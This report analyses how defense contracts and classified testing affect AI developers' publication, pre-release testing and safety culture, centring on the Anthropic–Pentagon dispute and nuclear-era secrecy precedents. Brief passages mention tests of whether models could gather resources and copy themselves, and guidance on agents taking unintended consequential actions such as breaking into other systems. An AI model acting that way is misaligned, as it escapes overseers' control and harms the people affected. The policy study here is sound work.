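# How ties to defense agencies change publication, testing and safety culture at advanced AI developers

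## What is civil-military integration, and which safety norms are at stake?

Civil-military integration is any formal arrangement that joins a civilian research organisation to a defense or intelligence agency, from a supply contract to full state control. AI developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, were slow to enter such arrangements but then did so quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's rules still barred military use of its models. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all held contracts with the US Department of Defense, and in 2026 the US National Security Agency began to examine models before their release.

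The term "civil-military integration" predates the advanced AI industry. The Office of Technology Assessment used it in *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994), when advising Congress on defense costs. Over four decades of Cold War, the defense industry had become largely isolated from commercial industry, which made defense goods more expensive. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that federal money and military needs drove earlier military technologies, whereas commercial companies pay for most AI research and aim it at civilian uses. Defense agencies therefore come to AI developers that already have safety norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish, what to test before release, and how to raise and answer concerns.

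### The US agencies and the secrecy rules

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. President Trump renamed it the Department of War in September 2025, although a formal name change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) buys AI systems and spreads their use through the armed forces. In late 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, because a presidential order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it is still better known as the CDAO.

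The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's classified networks. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government work, ranks the NSA's pool of cyber specialists among the deepest in government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers bring their models to CAISI voluntarily, according to NIST. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, with "super intelligence" in its name and CAISSI as its initials, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

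The government restricts classified information by formal order at three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), according to the damage a leak would do. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which the government gives after vetting, and a "need to know" the particular material. The government can ordinarily classify only what it owns, produces or controls, so a company's own research stays outside the system unless a tie to the government brings it in. The main exception is nuclear weapons data. Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens, which matters a lot to companies that recruit worldwide.

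### From a sale to state control

Ties differ in how much say they give the agency. In rising order of closeness:

1. **Selling a product.** In 2025 the CDAO (2025) was already offering military commands and the Joint Staff ordinary commercial language models through an Army online workspace.
2. **Adapting a product under a prototype agreement**, a flexible defense contract outside most ordinary procurement rules. The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, were for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks by itself, for military missions.
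3. **Placing staff with the military.** The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) introduced four technology executives as part-time reserve lieutenant colonels. One was OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and another was Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth.
4. **Submitting models to classified testing.** In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the agreements that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).
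5. **Accepting direction over research.** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, two unnamed people told Reuters, whose report appeared as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* in December 2026.
6. **State control.** During the Second World War the US Army ran the atomic bomb project and put university physicists to work in a secret laboratory under a general's command. No American AI developer is in that position.

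China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the civilian economy and the armed forces share technology, people and facilities, covers several of these steps.

This order is rough, and a closer tie does not always matter more. Staff placements, for example, are a close tie but have had little connection to the leading AI developers so far. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) announced three more officers, none of whom held a post at a leading AI developer, and Weil had left his job at OpenAI by then. The research pause matters more, but the evidence for it is less settled. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. The Reuters account is more specific (Anthropic in a holding pattern since October, Google at a standstill in November),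 which is some reason to prefer it, but it rests on anonymous sources.

Another reason classified testing is hard to categorize is that part of it requires no agreement with the developer. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. But a developer cannot opt out of the assessment itself, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and may never learn the result.

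### What the developers' norms looked like before

The publication norm came from universities. In 2017, Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and competitors built on it freely. As models became products, developers also began publishing system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

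Testing before release depended on voluntary commitments by developers. Anthropic adopted a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later did the same. In these frameworks, a company names in advance the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards each would require. The nonprofit now known as METR also tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could gather resources and copy themselves. The companies decided which outside evaluators got access, to what, and for how long. The Pentagon's own testing norm is test and evaluation, a formal process for showing that a system works safely and as intended before anyone uses it. A defense tie therefore adds a second set of tests with different aims, which may be stricter on some points and miss others.

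Safety culture is how an organisation reports faults, treats the people who report them and weighs safety against output in practice. At AI developers, its most visible form was open argument. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company or lose their shares, and it dropped the practice only after journalists exposed it. Any later decline in safety culture therefore has to be measured against a mixed record.

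The norms can also conflict. Scale AI built a 600-question test of risky chemistry knowledge with CAISI and ran about 30 leading models through it. Scale published the finding that models usually answered a question even after recognising that it had harmful uses. It withheld the test data because, its policy chief told FedScoop, models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. This kind of secrecy makes a test better but harder for outsiders to check. A security agency's involvement does not always add secrecy, however. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), CAISI and others published safety guidance with ten practices for handling cases in which an AI agent takes consequential actions that its user never intended, such as breaking into another system during a test.

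### How a tie can change a norm

Defense ties affect safety norms most directly through the law. Once a test result is classified, an employee who publishes it commits a crime, and the developer cannot include it in a system card. Readers of the card may also be unable to tell that anything is missing. The threshold for a covered frontier model is itself secret. Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

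Contract terms bind developers only if they agree to them. The June 2026 order makes early access to covered models subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and "insider-risk" requirements. Insider-risk rules are meant to stop employees from stealing or leaking, but depending on how the parties write them, they could also apply to an employee who takes a safety concern to an outside evaluator. Terms are likely to vary between developers, so a clause in one company's agreement is poor evidence about another's. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that they favour contracts they can negotiate and revise over fixed government requirements. The prototype agreement allows both negotiation and revision.

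Developers can also become dependent on the government as a customer, though its goodwill probably matters more than its money. An award with a ceiling of $200 million is small for a company like OpenAI, which was already taking in billions of dollars a year when it signed. But the same government sets export rules, buys for every other federal agency and decides how closely to examine a new model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the June order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, and stressed that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the key decision. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, yet VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no models or sources, so the claim should be treated with caution. If it is right, developers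 are yielding to government wishes that the order gives nobody the power to enforce.

Defense ties change a developer's culture most slowly through whom it hires, who gets a clearance, and who leaves. These staffing changes can shift the culture considerably even if no employee changes their mind. A presidential memorandum that accompanied the June order tells the NSA to build security partnerships with willing companies, and Horizon expects that these could include help with vetting personnel. The NSA is also considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Such requirements have rarely applied to theoretical science, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A rule like that would move foreign researchers off the work whatever their views. Employees who object to military customers may also resign, and people who like the mission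 may apply.

### The problem of cause

When a developer publishes less after signing a defense contract, the contract is often not the cause. Commercial secrecy was well under way before the Pentagon became a customer. In March 2023, while OpenAI still prohibited military use, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety.

The effect of dangerous capabilities is harder to separate from the effect of defense ties, because such capabilities lead to both the ties and the secrecy. Horizon attributes the current set of agencies involved to the leap in models' cyber abilities. The Treasury had little role in AI policy until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, and within months it was helping to design the classified benchmark. A model that can find weaknesses in the world's encryption would draw the NSA's attention,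 but it would also give any responsible company a reason to withhold its results, even if the NSA never contacted it. In such a case, the tie may explain little of the secrecy. The government can also restrict a developer without relying on a defense tie. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to one model.

Politics also makes it harder to tell why information is missing. When the CDAO changed its name, it redesigned its website, and the page that once listed its senior officials now shows two. Vincent could not get the Pentagon to confirm who runs Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence. The reason might be military secrecy, or it might equally be a messy rebranding, which the president ordered across the government, at an office where several senior posts are empty, according to one anonymous source.

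Three imperfect comparisons can help. The first is between the same developer's behavior before and after a tie. Changes are hard to attribute to the tie because the contracts, the jump in cyber abilities and a fierce commercial race all came within about two years. A change is stronger evidence if it follows a specific request and is limited to what was requested. If a company withheld cryptography results that the NSA had asked about but kept publishing equally hazardous work in biology, the request would be the likely reason.

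One can also compare developers that have defense ties with developers that don't, but almost no leading developer in the United States lacks them, and the full list is not public. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that when the NSA's deputy director described the government's testing program in August 2026, he did not say which companies had joined. The remaining comparison is between companies that agreed to more and companies that agreed to less or agreed later.

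The older cases are easier to study because their records are now largely open, including what officials and scientists wrote to each other at the time. Some of these cases resemble AI more than others. The state built the nuclear weapons laboratories and imposed secrecy from the start, so they had no earlier civilian norms to lose. Academic cryptography in the late 1970s is the closer match, because its researchers worked in universities and expected to publish, and the NSA wanted a say over their papers.

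## What have AI developers agreed to do for the Pentagon, and what did refusing cost?

By early 2025 OpenAI and Google had both loosened their limits on military uses of AI. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy for customers. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge, made after the Project Maven protests, to keep its AI out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Both changes came before the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, so nothing in those contracts forced them, though the prospect of more military business may well have. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* nevertheless presents them as part of the story of the contracts.

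Anthropic wrote a separate, looser policy for national security customers. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks targets without a person making the decision.

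### What the July 2025 agreements contain

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The agreements were not public until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

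All four agreements go beyond a software purchase and include a clause under which the company and the Pentagon share information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets built from military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis.

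The mission briefings bear directly on safety norms because one of their purposes is "to inform development / release of technologies". A company may therefore decide when to release a model partly on information that it can't share with the public or most of its own staff. The wording doesn't give the Pentagon power to delay or hurry a release.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their next models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". In principle, this improves safety because a buyer that knows about a hazard before delivery can plan for it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they rate the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on an AI arms race and speculative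 threats to human existence. Such forecasts are still better than none, but if the Pentagon relied on them alone, the companies would choose which dangers to look for.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, draws a harsher conclusion. She argues that the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, because "autonomous systems" are listed among the areas in which the companies will refine their models. The wording alone is weak evidence for this, since autonomous systems include supply vehicles and network defenses as well as weapons. Fuller descriptions might settle the question, but the government blacked out the deliverables that later amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

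### From prototypes to classified networks

Anthropic's Claude was at first the only leading model used on the Pentagon's classified networks, through the defense software company Palantir. xAI reached a deal for classified use in February 2026, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. OpenAI followed on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

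OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Nearly all of the limits on that use refer back to existing law or policy. The model may not direct autonomous weapons by itself where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. The Pentagon also may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

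On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance to their agreement. The system may not be "intentionally used" to watch Americans within the United States, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data the government has bought. According to Warren, the Pentagon regularly buys large datasets that include such data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Warren asked what happens to information about Americans that a search picks up by accident, which the word "intentionally" leaves unclear.

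OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI bases this claim more on how it delivers the model than on the contract's wording. It says the model will run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, with OpenAI's own safety stack and cleared staff involved. OpenAI also says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later government couldn't loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published passages only partly support this, since they give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023) but not for its surveillance directives.

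An amendment dated February 27, one of The Intercept's documents, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. OpenAI describes its cleared engineers and safety researchers as a safeguard. They are probably both a safeguard and a service to the military. An engineer at a command can see misuse that nobody at head office would notice, but is also there to make the system useful, and a security clearance limits who the engineer may tell.

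On May 1 the Pentagon announced a much wider set of agreements, with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model. The companies would deploy their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that some companies were still settling the details of their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcement did not mention payment.

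Having several suppliers has safety advantages. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems differ and make mistakes. She added that the Pentagon still had to train people to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

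Google has conceded the most, judging by the terms made public. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google's contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". More than 600 Google employees had asked management to refuse classified work. Google told the Examiner that it was committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it has not shown that it could enforce this consensus, which is not a contract term. OpenAI, by contrast, says it could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

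Much of the record is still missing. The Intercept has obtained only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and the government redacted its whole "System Oversight" section. The other companies' equivalent contracts are not yet public. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is only weak evidence that their classified contracts lack one. In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to keep its models' refusals to a minimum, but both parties say these are drafts released by mistake.

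Warren sent her letter on July 6 and set a deadline of July 20. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the words "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had made any company an offer it had not made to Anthropic. She also asked what safeguards the contracts contain on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information.

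### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had been a well-regarded supplier. The Pentagon had granted it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The dispute began that autumn over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its whole workforce access to commercial models. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare.

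Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, he mainly argued that the law had fallen behind AI, so a program could be lawful and still do what existing statutes were meant to prevent. He also said Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. He presented both risks as model failures that a developer knows about and a customer does not. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

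Anthropic also had answers to the charge that it wanted control over military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The company's limits on use were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

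### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon held that a supplier may not restrict lawful operations, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On this view, Congress, the courts and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that adds its own prohibitions is making part of that decision without having been elected. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would set the limits on military use.

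A practical argument also supported the Pentagon's position, since commanders need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. Michael claimed that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to phone the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this episode with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael concluded that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. But Claude was the only leading model on the classified networks, so commanders who depended on it had some reason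 to want a stronger guarantee.

The Pentagon's last argument was that nobody can fully inspect a large model. In July, Justice Department lawyers told a court that such models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). A supplier might therefore train its own policy preferences into the next version without the customer noticing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. In his view, a supplier creates uncertainty when it stays inside critical systems while reserving control over their lawful uses.

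The government conceded in court that the argument from opacity applies to every developer. The argument about who decides is stronger, but Anthropic's offer to leave partly answers it. A customer that cannot accept a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and the disagreement could have ended that way until February 27.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defense. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implied that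 the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

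### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
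| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation and both bans | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The March injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. In April, the judges ruled on the balance of harms without deciding who was right. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

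In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied largely on timing. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, had praised the company throughout, and raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and had never explained why a milder measure would not be enough. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

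The Pentagon responded within about a week. "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", Michael wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct on the law, although the headline makes this sound like defiance. The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, and Lin had no power over it.

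Three weeks later the appeals court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that its motives didn't matter, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the argument that Anthropic can't reach a model already in use, the majority said that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old versions forever. The majority also found no retaliation, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

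Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the act's definition lists manipulation beside verbs such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

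The two rulings disagree mainly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government acted because of public criticism, while the appeals court found that it acted because of the term the developer refused. The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, one designation is void, but the other keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

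### What the refusal cost

Anthropic immediately lost government business. The Pentagon ended its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and forbade contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on defense work. Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex issued stop-work orders.

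Private customers also became worried. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that estimate in a lawsuit in which it needed to show harm, and the March injunction stopped the measures before anyone could test the estimate. The surviving designation is narrower but still has effects outside the Pentagon. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

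Yet the government kept dealing with Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban. In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not believe their own warnings. It also suggests that a developer can survive a refusal if the government badly wants its model, but a company with an ordinary product may be less protected.

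### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

In June the president made part of the Pentagon's position general policy through National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI across the defense and intelligence agencies. It allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, as quoted in Michael Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). Klare thinks the aim is to prevent another company from imposing terms that the government has not authorised.

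The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" set a fairly high standard. A company that refused one clause in one negotiation would not obviously meet it, but one that enforced its own usage policy against an agency several times might. The penalty, termination, is milder than Anthropic's because the supplier loses its contract but other customers are not warned against buying from it.

Other parts of the memorandum strengthen safety norms. It requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, for AI systems throughout the national security agencies. Klare considers this a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The memorandum also prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, but this only partly addresses Anthropic's concern, which was about surveillance that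 the law permits.

### Does punishing one refusal weaken every developer's limits?

In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Henderson wrote in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

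OpenAI's contract is evidence that Anthropic's punishment did not frighten developers out of asking for limits. Within hours of the punishment, OpenAI obtained limits on the same two subjects, and three days later it won firmer language on surveillance. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation.

The two companies' limits differ in scope. Anthropic's would have applied to lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control, and Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic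 lost the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic's stricter limits also had no technical safeguards behind them. If OpenAI can check for misuse itself, as it describes, its weaker clause may restrain the military more than a strict one that nobody can monitor.

The order of events also makes it hard to blame the punishment for the "all lawful purposes" wording. Hegseth required it on January 9, seven weeks before he acted against Anthropic. xAI had its deal by February 23, and at a meeting the next day Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The demand came from a buyer with great bargaining power, and competition between developers added much of the pressure to accept it. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. That pressure would come from rivals' deals, with or without a designation. The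 punishment could have influenced Google's terms, since Google signed its classified deal two months after Hegseth acted against Anthropic. But Google had given up its weapons pledge a year before, so it may have had few limits left to defend.

The punishment changed the risk of refusing, and the court rulings affect that risk more than the contracts do. Under Lin's judgment, a developer that refuses a term can lose the Pentagon as a customer but nothing more, and that ruling alone would leave the critics' claim weak. The appeals court's September ruling clears the government of retaliating against speech, but it gives developers less protection when they refuse. On Lin's account of the facts, a company might have stayed safe by refusing quietly, whereas on the appeals court's account the refusal itself was the reason for exclusion, and good motives are no defense. Anthropic argues in its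 petition that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also sees more uncertainty for contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

So the claim is probably too strong for contracts signed by May 2026 and more plausible for those signed after September, unless the full appeals court intervenes. Direct evidence would be a case in which a developer asked for a limit on lawful uses after Anthropic's exclusion, then got it, left the talks or dropped the request. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its talks with any other company had failed, and why.

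## What happened to publication when nuclear physics and cryptography came under defense agencies?

AI developers' defense contracts are too recent and too heavily redacted to show how they affect publication over decades. Nuclear physics and cryptography are better evidence. Researchers in both fields expected to publish, and defense agencies wanted to keep some of their results secret. Physicists mostly accepted secrecy, but cryptographers mostly did not.

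### Physicists censored themselves first

In nuclear physics, secrecy began with the scientists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, British colleagues found the idea alien to science and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patents.

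News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, by their estimate about two per split atom, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Fermi, who still disliked secrecy, said he would accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay printing.

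Szilard and his friends had worked out a plan in which authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The editor of the *Physical Review*, a fission group in Washington and several leading British physicists were willing to take part.

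The French group under Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in open science, and his group also worried that if others published first, the French could lose both the credit and the money for developing nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees backed the plan for secrecy, and a mistaken news report had convinced the group that the Americans had already announced the key result. On April 22, 1939, the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programs.

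The second attempt succeeded, largely because war had broken out and the plan now needed only American laboratories to agree. The US government still left the matter to the scientists. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactor design. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold his, which predicted that a reactor would create a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. On June 15 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step in creating that element.

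The protests over that paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. (Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, but Weart places it around June.) Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

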